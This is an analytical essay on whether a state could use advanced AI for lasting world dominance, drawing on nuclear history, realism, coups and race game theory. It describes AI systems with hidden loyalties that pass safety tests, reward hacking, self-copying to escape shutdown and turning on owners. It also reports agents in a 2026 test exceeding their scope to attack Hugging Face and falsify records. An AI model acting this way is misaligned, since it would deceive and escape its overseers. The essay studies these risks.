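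When Bertrand Russell supported preventive war, he mostly wanted to use the threat of it to make Moscow accept international control of atomic weapons. John von Neumann was more impatient. A LessWrong discussion, *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, quotes him as saying, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not one o'clock?" Historians usually date this remark to 1950, after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb.

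President Truman's government never adopted the idea of preventive war. NSC 68, a secret review of American strategy from April 1950, called it "generally unacceptable to Americans" and expressed doubt that it would work.

### The Baruch Plan

The gentle way for the United States to use its nuclear monopoly was to trade it for a strong international authority. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented such a plan to the United Nations. An international agency would control uranium and thorium mining and all dangerous nuclear technology, and no great power could veto penalties. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

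Stalin had several reasons to refuse. The Soviet Union and its allies could easily have lost any vote in the Security Council or the General Assembly. Inspectors would have entered a secretive country, and the Soviets would have had to stop their own bomb programme while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would also have known how to make more, even after giving those up. The Soviet government instead proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones before setting up any system of control. In December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not go ahead without Soviet agreement.

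If both sides had accepted the plan, the result might have grown into a singleton in Bostrom's sense, but the United States would not have controlled it, because the American government would also have had to obey the agency.

### Was the monopoly decisive?

Bostrom says only that the United States "may have had" a decisive military advantage, or been in a position to get one. Evidence from the time suggests that it did not. In May 1949, a committee under the American general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, in a country that had won the Second World War despite losing about 27 million. The committee expected the attack to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender by itself.

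A commenter on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading-group post about Bostrom's chapter, similarly argues that the Soviet Union might have responded to a few bombs by overrunning the rest of Europe. It had already recovered from losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942.

The American nuclear monopoly was not much use for intimidation either. While it lasted, Communists took power in Czechoslovakia and conquered most of China, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin for almost a year.

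The United States also did not know how long its nuclear monopoly would last. In 1949, shortly before the American government learned of the first Soviet nuclear test, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for one was mid-1953. The government expected about four more years, so it had little reason to rush into a terrible war. It also could not have bombed every Soviet nuclear site, because it did not know where they all were.

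The monopoly is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than people often suppose. The United States may have held back out of decency, or because it could not have won quickly, and the record supports both explanations. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, the comparison between superintelligence and the early atomic age is only partly useful. Unlike an atomic bomb, an AI system might help a state govern, for example by finding hidden laboratories, reading intercepted messages and running a police force.

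### Why people hold back

Bostrom lists several reasons why a human organisation might not use a decisive advantage to form a singleton. He does so mainly to argue that a superintelligence acting for itself would have fewer such reasons. Only some of these reasons would still apply to a government using AI as a tool.

People usually gain less from each additional amount of land or money. Bostrom's example is that a state will not normally risk all its territory for a 10% chance of making it ten times larger. Suppose a state values territory by its square root, so that four times as much land is only twice as good. The gamble is then worth 0.1 × √10, or about 0.32, compared with 1 for keeping its current territory. The state would refuse unless the chance of success was above about 32%. If AI raised that chance to 95%, the state would accept, so diminishing returns deter conquest only while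 it is risky.

People also follow rules that do not maximise anything. They may stop when they have enough, refuse to do certain things whatever the benefits, or act as they think a president or an officer should. NSC 68 expressed a view of this kind. Better technology does not remove such rules directly, but it might make them easier to get round, since a leader who would never burn a city might be willing to disable its army.

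Uncertainty about the outcome is another restraint. Revolutions often disappoint the people who start them, and nobody has ever tried to rule the whole world with AI. Better forecasts could weaken this restraint by making leaders more confident, though perhaps more confident than they should be.

A conspiracy to seize power is hard to coordinate because every member has to fear the others. If 60 people out of 100 can seize power and exclude the other 40, then 35 of the 60 can later exclude the remaining 25. Any of the original 100 might therefore prefer to keep the existing rules. This restraint depends on a seizure of power needing many people. KatjaGrace mentions "AI solutions to loyalty issues" among the things that might help a leading project stay ahead, and automated soldiers would make the agreement of human soldiers less important.

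Bostrom also mentions the lives and money that conquest would take, and this is the factor AI could change most. World conquest by nuclear war would have taken an almost unthinkable amount of both. He imagines instead a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without killing anyone, or use brilliant propaganda to persuade their populations to support disarmament. Such a country would be much more tempted to take over the world.

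AI could thus weaken the restraints that come from danger, expense and the need for willing helpers. Restraint would then have to come more from moral and legal rules, which depend heavily on who is in charge.

### The case that any leader would try

Offensive realism, a theory of international relations, gives the character of leaders much less weight. Its best-known advocate, the political scientist John Mearsheimer, argues in The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* that states have no police force to call when another state attacks them and cannot be sure of one another's intentions. In his view, each state is therefore safest when it is much stronger than its competitors, and its ultimate aim is to be the hegemon, the only great power in the system.

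*A Calculus of Power*, Gowan's review of Mearsheimer's main book, compares this theory with Kenneth Waltz's. Waltz thought that a state reaching for dominance would provoke the others to unite against it, so sensible states would settle for enough power to be safe. Mearsheimer replies that no state can know how much power is enough, or how strong its rivals will be in ten or twenty years. He writes that only a "misguided state" would pass up a chance at hegemony.

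*Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system* (Tinnirello, 2019) applies the theory to AI, and Rendall and colleagues cite it for their point about hierarchy replacing anarchy. By the same reasoning, a government that was a year ahead would know that its chance to dominate might disappear when a rival caught up, and that the rival might then try to dominate it. Fear could push it to act even if it did not want an empire. According to *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), advocates of an American race to superintelligence present it as protection against a rival's advantage, not as a path to hegemony.

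But Mearsheimer himself thinks that no country can achieve global hegemony. Oceans make it hard to conquer distant great powers, and nationalism makes it hard to occupy even a weak country that hates its occupiers. He thinks a state can at most hope to dominate its own region, as the United States has dominated the Western Hemisphere since the end of the nineteenth century. Even there, the United States does not control every country. Cuba, about 150 kilometres from Florida, kept a hostile Communist government through decades of American pressure.

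AI would have to overcome both obstacles before offensive realism could predict a bid for the whole world. Hans Morgenthau, another realist, wrote in the 1967 edition of *Politics Among Nations* that no technological obstacle to a worldwide empire remained. But US-backed South Vietnam lost the Vietnam War eight years later, which suggests that superior technology did not guarantee control of even a single country.

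### Law, allies and the cost of occupation

Critics of offensive realism point to occasions when states passed up chances to gain power. Gowan's best example is Germany in 1905. Japan had just defeated Russia, which left France without a useful ally, and Germany could have attacked. It did not, and Mearsheimer concedes that his theory cannot explain why. Gowan suggests that Germany's rulers may have cared more about saving the Russian monarchy from revolution. Rosecrance (2011), in *War and Peace*, argues that states sometimes do not use capabilities they clearly have, because of alliances, democracy, ideology and economic ties. Slenzok, in *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, criticises the whole school for treating each state as a single actor and ignoring its internal politics.

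Internal politics can restrain a government. In the United States, Congress has the power to declare war and controls federal spending, courts can block orders, and officers must refuse unlawful ones. These restraints would be weaker if a president could act in secret and within hours, or if a small group controlled the AI. China's and Russia's leaders face fewer legal limits, but they too need generals and officials to carry out their orders.

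Allies restrain a leading state because it needs their help. American forces, for example, rely on bases, ports and intelligence that dozens of countries provide by choice. A government that began to rule its allies would turn them into opponents and lose their help just as it took on the rest of the world. Advanced AI might make such a government less dependent on foreign bases and factories, though probably not soon.

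American military planners commonly use a rule of thumb that controlling a hostile population takes about 20 troops for every 1,000 people. Applied to everyone outside the United States, this would require nearly 160 million troops, or roughly 120 times the number of American troops now on active duty. If one person could supervise 100 machines that each did a soldier's job, the human force would shrink to 1.6 million, but the United States would still have to build and maintain 160 million machines. Those machines would need to do much harder things than fly in formation, including searching homes, settling disputes and telling rebels from civilians.

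The rule is crude, and a conqueror would not need to patrol every village. Empires have usually governed through local rulers. About 1,000 senior officials of the Indian Civil Service ran British India, with a population of around 300 million, because many Indians worked under them. Such an arrangement needs few officials from the ruling country as long as people cooperate, and when enough Indians refused, Britain did not have the resources to stay.

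### The conquistadors

Some writers think the Spanish conquests show that a sufficiently advanced invader would need little force. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and had conquered the Aztec capital by August 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men. One participant in the discussion of KatjaGrace's post cites both cases as examples of a decisive strategic advantage and argues that two successes were unlikely to be a fluke.

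Others in the same discussion object that the Spaniards had a great deal of help. They took rulers hostage, their diseases killed enormous numbers of people, and many local enemies of the empires joined them. The historical record supports these objections. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other local allies joined the siege of the Aztec capital, a few months after smallpox had killed the emperor. Cortés had also gained several hundred Spaniards when most of the men sent to arrest him changed sides. In Peru, Pizarro arrived just after a civil war.

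Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, replied that an AI trying to take over the world would have allies too. The takeover might look like a world war among human factions, with the AI advising one of them and ending up in charge. A state could also gain allies by using AI to find discontented generals, provinces and parties in rival countries. This reply makes the analogy more useful but changes its lesson. Cortés's steel and horses helped him as much as they did because many of the Aztec Empire's subjects already wanted it to fall. A large lead in technology might do much less against a united country.

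Spain also took time to establish its power and eventually lost it. An independent Inca state held out in the mountains until 1572. Spain then governed most of the region until the early nineteenth century, when Napoleon's invasion of Spain threw its monarchy into crisis and revolts broke out in the colonies. American-born descendants of the colonists led many of these revolts. Spanish rule had lasted about three centuries, which is very long for an empire but much shorter than a singleton would have to last.

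### What permanent rule would require

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how a leading state could reassure others, counts an advantage as decisive only if its holder can sustain it indefinitely. Winning control and keeping it are easier to judge separately, because a state could win control but fail to keep it.

Even a small yearly risk of losing power eventually ends almost any regime. A world ruler with a 1% risk each year would have a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. For a 50% chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need to keep the yearly risk below 0.07%.

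A regime can last forever only if its yearly risk of falling shrinks fast enough. If the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the yearly risks add up to only about 20% over all time, which leaves roughly an 82% chance that the regime never falls. The theory of a permanent singleton therefore assumes that each year in power would make the next one safer. AI could make this more plausible if the ruler's surveillance and weapons kept improving while everyone else's did not.

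Revolt is the most obvious danger. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees for 16 million people. At the same ratio, a world government would need around 45 million. AI could do much of this work by monitoring calls, tracking people through cities with facial recognition and detecting when they began to organise.

Surveillance alone would not be enough. The Stasi knew a great deal about the opposition in October 1989, when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The government had assembled thousands of armed men, but they did not shoot, and within weeks the Berlin Wall had opened. Machines that always obeyed would remove that hesitation, so combining automated surveillance with automated force is much more worrying than either alone. Rendall and colleagues think the fear of enduring totalitarian rule is reasonable, given how much superintelligence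 could help a state coerce and manipulate people.

Succession is harder to automate, because rulers die and their successors may want something else. Mikhail Gorbachev inherited control of Eastern Europe and decided not to use force to keep it. A democracy that ruled the world would face this possibility at every election. A dictator might try to prevent it by instructing AI systems to preserve his policies after his death, but then the AI would be making the decisions, and his country might no longer control it.

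A permanent ruler would also have to stop anyone from inventing something that could defeat it. Small, secret AI projects would be the hardest to find, and Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. One commenter on KatjaGrace's post doubts that a dominant AI could ever clear the world of small, inconspicuous rivals. Another replies that it could let them exist as long as none became powerful enough to threaten it. The ruler would still need inspectors who could not be fooled or bribed to keep checking the world's computers and laboratories.

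AI might be able to meet each of these conditions, but no regime has ever met them all, even within one country.

### A lead, hegemony or a singleton

A decisive advantage could therefore have several outcomes besides a world ruled by its holder.

| Outcome | What other states could still do | What could end it | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing lead | Run their own affairs and catch up | Copying, spying or independent invention | The American nuclear monopoly |
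| Hegemony | Govern themselves and sometimes defy the leader | The rise of a rival, or the leader's decline | The United States after 1991 |
| Singleton under one state | Only what the ruling state allowed | Nothing, if it was a true singleton | None |
| Singleton by agreement | Share in common decisions and obey the common rules | Nothing, if it was a true singleton | The Baruch Plan, had it succeeded and grown |

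New technology has usually given only a temporary lead. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a section to KatjaGrace's post, points out that inventors normally sell or lease their inventions, because a technology is worth more when more people use it. American AI companies do the same, and every foreign customer gains some of the benefits.

Hegemony seems more likely than a singleton if a state gained a large lead and kept it for years. The state could demand trade privileges, forbid certain weapons and overthrow a few hostile governments without policing every city. This would take fewer resources than ruling the world and be easier to justify to voters and allies. Rivals with nuclear weapons could still limit its hegemony. But hegemony could gradually become something worse if each new threat gave the state a reason to inspect and control a little more.

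States could form a singleton by agreement instead of conquest, but they would have to trust one another first. At the Reykjavík summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share American missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, and said the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. Several writers now propose an international agency or monopoly for advanced AI, modelled partly on the Baruch Plan. Such an agreement could be easier to betray than one on nuclear weapons, because a country that left might need only a copy of the model and enough chips to run it, whereas a country that left a nuclear partnership would still need reactors and uranium.

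## Whose interests would such a system serve?

The fourth premise is that the AI system would keep serving the state that built it. A state consists of many people who want different things, so the system might serve the public, the government or only a few people at the top. The company that trained it might keep some control, or nobody might control it.

### When a state disagrees with itself

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law, banned political activity and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Members of parliament got past the police, some by climbing the fence, and 190 of them voted unanimously to end martial law. Crowds gathered outside to protect them.

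The armed forces were divided too. The special forces commander later testified that Yoon had phoned and ordered him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he did not do it. A colonel testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge on the way to the Assembly. Yoon, who had given up after about six hours, disputed such accounts. When the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025, it said parliament had been able to vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly.

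Suppose the soldiers had been machines built to serve South Korea. Yoon was the elected president and commander-in-chief, but parliament had a constitutional right to end martial law. If the machines obeyed the commander-in-chief, they might have emptied the chamber before parliament could vote. To obey the constitution instead, they would have had to recognise within about two and a half hours that an order was unlawful, while the president insisted that it was lawful. The designers would have had to choose between these rules in advance, and an instruction to "serve the state" would not have helped them choose.

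A lead over foreign rivals could make such conflicts more one-sided. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a superintelligence able to overpower other countries would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to survive. A country racing to build it would have to work quickly and in secret, so the public would have little say in its use.

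The argument depends on what gives the state its lead. Missile interceptors would be of little use against judges or journalists, but a system that could break into any network, predict protests and write persuasive propaganda would work just as well on citizens as on foreigners.

### Soldiers who cannot refuse

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Coup leaders have always needed other people to carry weapons, run ministries and keep the electricity on. Those people can refuse, but AI could do their work instead.

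A president or general could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI project could secretly train a system that passes every safety test but serves him when it matters. If that system later helped to train its successors, it might pass the hidden loyalty on to them. A few insiders could also keep the best AI to themselves and use it for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design until they had enough power for a coup.

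Davidson and his colleagues note that a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, as long as the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. A few automated units, rather than a fully automated army, might therefore be enough if their owner could also disrupt everyone else's communications for a day.

They propose safeguards for both companies and governments. A company should write rules that forbid its models to help with a coup, and let independent testers try to make the models break those rules. It should also search its models, training data and code for hidden loyalties. Its security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from using a version without the rules. Several independent organisations should have access to its best systems, so that no small group has a monopoly.

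Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no one person can command enough automated forces to stage a coup. Legislatures need their own technical experts to oversee the most advanced projects. Davidson and his colleagues also advise against putting all advanced AI development into one national project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

Commanders may dislike the first of these rules because a weapon that can refuse an illegal order might also refuse a legal one in the middle of a battle, and an enemy could try to trick it into doing so. American officials raised a similar fear in their dispute with Anthropic. Human soldiers can also be wrong about the law, but an army can question and retrain one soldier, whereas a mistake in a model could affect every machine that runs it.

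Designing AI systems to obey the law is also poor protection if the people seizing power can change the law. A president with a loyal majority in parliament might first pass emergency powers, which a law-abiding army of machines would then enforce. Giving more organisations access to the best systems makes a monopoly less likely but creates more places where a foreign spy could steal them.

A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong argues that anyone who used AI to take over a country would have to trust the AI to do it and could not easily use people to keep it under control. An AI with goals of its own could then very easily keep the power. If the AI did hand over the country as instructed, the reader adds, this would at least suggest that people had learned to make AI do what they meant.

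The plotters might therefore lose too, which gives them good reason not to try, but ambitious people do not always plan carefully. Human armies do not guarantee protection against coups either. Officers have seized power in Mali, Myanmar and Niger since 2020, and enough of their soldiers cooperated. Machines that reliably refused to take part in a coup could be safer than those armies. The danger comes from building machines that obey whoever is in charge, which is the simplest behavior to ask for and probably what most leaders would prefer.

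### The company that built it

The people who train a model get to know it before military officers do, and may be able to change it after the military receives it. A government that buys the finished model would need to inspect the training data and code to check for a hidden loyalty, and might still miss one.

Turchin and Denkenberger (2019), in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, suspect that the first person to launch a self-improving system would be unusually dangerous. If many teams could launch one and most hesitated, the first to do so would probably have more appetite for risk and power than the others. The system might then be perfectly loyal to its maker and still be bad for everyone else. They say this effect requires many teams, most of them holding back. It would be weaker among a handful of large companies that all intend to go ahead.

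A company would struggle to defy its own government for long, because it needs electricity, chips and buildings on territory the state controls, and police can arrest its directors. It could do so only if its AI became powerful enough to protect it, and a watchful government would probably step in before then. An alliance of a few executives with a few senior officials seems more plausible than a company ruling on its own, since the executives could provide the system and the officials could block investigations.

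### The alignment problem

The discussion so far has assumed that someone controls the system. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intended. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways to fail. The makers may state the goal badly. Developers also train many systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and capable systems often find ways to earn the reward without doing what the developers wanted. Even when a system behaves well in training, its makers generally don't know why, because many different goals would produce the same behaviour. They may discover that its goal differs from the one they intended only when it faces a situation unlike its training. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced models can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

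A war would be very different from training, because an army cannot simulate an enemy who is trying something new, even if it runs thousands of simulated battles. If the army judged an AI by how many targets its reports listed as destroyed, the AI might learn to destroy targets, or just to report them destroyed. Both would earn the same score in an exercise if nobody checked the wreckage.

Rendall and colleagues worry mainly that a superintelligence would harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, for example by using resources that people need. It would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it could hardly achieve its goal afterwards. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send copies of itself to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. Rivals of the state that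 built the system would then have it too.

Rendall and colleagues warn that the "hierarch" at the top of the world order might then be the AI itself. It would not serve the state that built it, and that state might even be in the most danger, because its leaders would be best placed to shut the AI down.

Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Hadshar, who has also written on coups, reviewed the evidence that year and thought it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large threat to humanity's existence or that it poses none. Fearon, who doubts that AI could defeat nuclear deterrence, asks how anyone can define a superintelligence that by assumption nobody can yet imagine. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can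 be hard to imagine without being improbable. They are right, but their point gives no reason to think the threat is probable.

### Would it seek military power?

Turchin and Denkenberger make a stronger claim. They think that a self-improving AI would seek military power almost whatever its final goal, even if that goal were to help people. They build on earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, who argued that very different AI systems would all find it useful to survive and gather resources. Their argument has four steps:

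1. The AI's goals require it to survive for a long time, or they extend over the whole Earth and beyond.
2. Goals of that kind conflict with the plans of others, including the AI's owners, governments, rival teams and any other advanced AI.
3. The AI is therefore more likely to succeed if it can overpower these rivals, so it acquires the means to do so.
4. An AI with more modest goals has to behave the same way while the contest lasts, or it will lose to one that does.

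An AI might be told to protect everyone on Earth from disease forever. It could do this better if it could stop governments from switching it off and companies from building AIs that spread disease, so a kind purpose would lead it towards cyber weapons and spies. Turchin and Denkenberger compare this with the Soviet Union, whose rulers promised workers a better life and then spent a huge share of the country's resources on arms. They fear that an AI might likewise never return to its original purpose, since there could always be another enemy to prepare for.

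They define militarization as creating the means to kill an opponent, or to change his will without negotiating, together with a strategy for winning. This definition is broad enough to include one of their examples of how an AI might slow down a rival team, which is calling its researchers late at night to disturb or frighten them.

The first step is open to doubt because an AI's goals need not be so large. Armed forces give orders every day that are limited in space and time, such as an order to guard one harbour until Friday with a fixed number of drones. A system with only that goal would gain little from controlling a continent. The best reply is that the system might have learned a different goal in training, which is the alignment problem. But then the argument needs empirical evidence about what goals training produces.

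Conflict also doesn't necessarily lead to weapons. Most companies would be safer from their competitors with private armies, but they don't raise them, because the police would intervene. Turchin and Denkenberger cite a model in which intelligent agents trade and cooperate for as long as that benefits them more than taking things by force. An AI about as strong as its rivals might therefore bargain, though a far stronger one would have less reason to.

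The fourth step requires several AI systems to arrive at nearly the same time. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams were to succeed at random points within one year, the second would follow the first by about eight hours. They admit that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence. With only ten serious teams, the average gap would be about 33 days, which might be long enough in an intelligence explosion for the first system to get far ahead of the others.

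The argument that competition would push an AI to arm fits awkwardly with the claim that one system would dominate the world. Competition could push several evenly matched systems to arm, but none would have a decisive advantage. A system far ahead of the others would face no such pressure. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that even a lone AI would need to prevent rivals from appearing later. But that would matter only to a system with long-lasting goals, so their answer still depends on the argument's first step, that the system would have such goals.

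They also consider the objection that a superintelligent system would foresee how an arms race could distort its values, and would hold back. They think this could work for a single AI but not for several. Scientists from the Manhattan Project warned of a nuclear arms race in 1945, but their warning did not stop it. This reply is fair, because foreseeing the harm does little to help a party that cannot trust the other side to hold back too.

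Turchin and Denkenberger's most worrying point is that an AI could help its owners gain power and then turn on them. An AI that rebelled early would have to fight its makers while it was still trying to improve itself, whereas one that cooperated would have their help. The makers most interested in power over the outside world would probably be armed forces, so Turchin and Denkenberger expect cooperative military projects to win. If this is right, a government could learn little from years of perfect service about how the system would behave once it no longer needed the government.

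### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

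The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside the scope of their tasks, but they joined in anyway. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test would be scored. Some also falsified small parts of the records of their actions.

The investigation had serious limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the range of dates they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to AI models. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they had to rely on AI agents that were often unreliable. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), one of these agents had taken part in the attack. Cotra did not believe it had deceived them, but she could not be certain.

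One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot". It is strong evidence that today's agents may knowingly exceed their authority, even when their developer has tried to confine them. An army could face the same problem if it judged its agents by results. It would also struggle to investigate during a war, when it would have even less time and an enemy might be altering the records too.

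The incident is much weaker evidence that a military AI would try to rule. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the findings suggests that they sought weapons, territory or lasting power. Their behavior fits the worry about badly chosen rewards better than it fits Turchin and Denkenberger's theory. The agents were also taking part in a hacking exercise, and a military logistics or targeting system might have far fewer chances to break into anything.

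It is also unclear how much the behaviour could change with better training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants outsiders to examine after such incidents. They include whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the causes. A defence ministry would need the same answers before putting a similar model in charge of anything important.

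### Can armed forces keep control?

There are good reasons to expect control to improve. Developers can limit a system's permissions, require a person to approve dangerous actions, and use separate systems to check one another. They can also learn from failures, if someone notices them and they are small enough to survive. OpenAI's agents left enough written reasoning for outsiders to work out much of what the agents had been trying to do.

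Armed forces also have strong reasons to insist on control. A weapon they cannot control may kill their own side or start a war nobody wanted, and generals do not want to take orders from a machine. Both the AGI provision of the American defence act and Rong and Hu's essay in *PLA Daily* call for human control.

But armed forces also want speed and reliability, which can conflict with control. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting coded locks to its nuclear weapons so that nobody could use them without permission. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that for years the code for Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, because commanders did not want the lock to delay a launch. The Air Force denies this. Hegseth's order to accept "imperfect alignment" for the sake of speed shows that the same temptation exists with AI.

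Better security around the AI will probably not be enough. Cotra told Axios that relying only on secure test environments was a "losing battle", since the agents would be much more capable in six months and, if their motives were the same, would look harder for gaps. She wants developers to agree on minimum standards and find ways to keep models from being inclined to cheat.

How much time engineers will have depends on how fast AI improves. If progress stays gradual, they can study each generation before building the next. But Katzke and Futerman argue that only an extremely rapid leap would give one state a decisive advantage, and that such a leap is also when losing control is most likely. The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because faster improvement makes it more plausible that one state could overpower the rest but less plausible that it would still control its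 AI.

Even if alignment fully succeeded, someone would still have to decide whose orders the AI should follow. An AI that always obeyed its commander would give generals the control they want, but it would also make a coup easier. An AI that refused unlawful orders would protect the public better, but the state would then have to rely on the AI's judgement of the law, even when officials most wanted to overrule it.

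## How the prospect changes what rival states do now

Leaders who believe that the first state to build a powerful enough AI will dominate the world have reason to hurry, spy and threaten their rivals long before anyone has built one.

In 1960 John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap", a widespread belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead of the United States in long-range missiles. The Soviets had only a handful ready to fire, as American satellite photographs soon indicated, but the belief helped to drive an arms race. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by 1970 the Soviet Union had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles of its own.

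Photographs could expose that mistake because people can count missiles. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count, and that tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same data centres and disagree about who was ahead. Each might then expect to win a war, especially if hackers had secretly weakened one side's systems.

A winner-takes-all prize makes this security dilemma worse. A country that falls behind in tanks can build more next year, but a country that expects the winner of the AI race to rule permanently cannot count on being able to catch up later. Even a small chance of losing may then seem to justify large risks.

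RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated what danger the United States would face if China reached AGI before an American company did. Their views on the advantage of being first affected how seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity recommended action against China's progress. Real officials would have more information and more to lose, but they would also have to judge the value of being first.

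Governments are not yet acting as if they are in an all-out race. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted that states were investing relatively little in frontier AI, that researchers still moved between countries and leading companies, and that anyone could download many frontier models. The United States has since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Rendall and colleagues worry that such talk could push China into a race it had not planned to join.

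### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. People who want the United States to race normally assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that other governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and consider what else they imply.

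If Chinese and Russian leaders understood what superintelligence could do, they would see an American project as a threat to their countries' existence that they had to stop before it was finished. They might choose a limited attack with hackers or conventional missiles, hoping the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the runners-up regularly resorted to direct military conflict.

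They also think American advocates have given rivals cause for alarm. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could race without a serious danger of war:

- Rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing either, and the United States would have no need to.
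- The United States might hide its progress. Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work, because a project of that size would use so much energy, equipment and staff.
- Rivals might think they could win. They would then have less reason to attack, but the race would be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

Better security could stop spies from stealing the American model and erasing the US lead, but rivals would then have more reason to attack. A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI and prevent the people who run the AI from taking over the country.

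The answer to the first escape route overlooks that a government might race in the hope of finishing before its rival understands the stakes, because it expects the rival to understand them soon. The argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country could seek a general lead in technology without such a race.

They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if the chance of war, lost control or political upheaval is more than negligible. But they take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and a simple game shows that the size of that risk matters a great deal.

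### A race between two states

Suppose two states must each decide whether to race or hold back. The numbers here are invented. Winning is worth 100, being dominated is worth −100, and a catastrophe is worth −1,000 to each state. If both hold back, each gets 0. If there is no catastrophe, a state that races alone wins 90% of the time, and its rival wins the other 10%, perhaps by stealing the finished model; if both race, each wins half the time.

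Let the chance of catastrophe be 5% with one racer and 10% with two. A state's average result is then:

- 0.95 × (90 − 10) − 0.05 × 1,000 = 76 − 50 = **26** if it races alone;
- 0.95 × (10 − 90) − 0.05 × 1,000 = −76 − 50 = **−126** if it holds back while its rival races;
- 0.90 × (50 − 50) − 0.10 × 1,000 = **−100** if both race.

If its rival holds back, a state gets 26 by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets −100 by racing and −126 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by racing whatever the other does, but when both race, each gets −100 instead of the 0 it would get if both held back.

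Now let the chance of catastrophe be 10% with one racer and 20% with two. A lone racer gets 0.90 × 80 − 100 = −28, and a state that holds back alone gets −72 − 100 = −172. If both race, each gets −200. Holding back is now the best choice whatever the rival does. With risks in between, the best choice can depend on what the rival does.

| Chance of catastrophe with one racer / two racers | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
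|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 10% | 0 | 26 | −126 | −100 | Race |
| 8% / 12% | 0 | −6 | −154 | −120 | Do what the rival does |
| 10% / 20% | 0 | −28 | −172 | −200 | Hold back |

Katzke and Futerman think the real situation resembles the 8% and 12% case, which they call a trust dilemma. Each state would rather hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. They add that inspections would not have to be perfect, because a state would need only enough confidence in its rival's restraint. That means more than 84% confidence with the payoffs in the table, but only about 11% with the payoffs they use as an illustration. Nobody can measure the real payoffs, so their optimism about imperfect inspections is hard to check.

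Governments would also act on their own estimates of the risks, which might be wrong. If both thought the chances of catastrophe were 5% and 10% when they were really 10% and 20%, they would race, and the average outcome would be −200.

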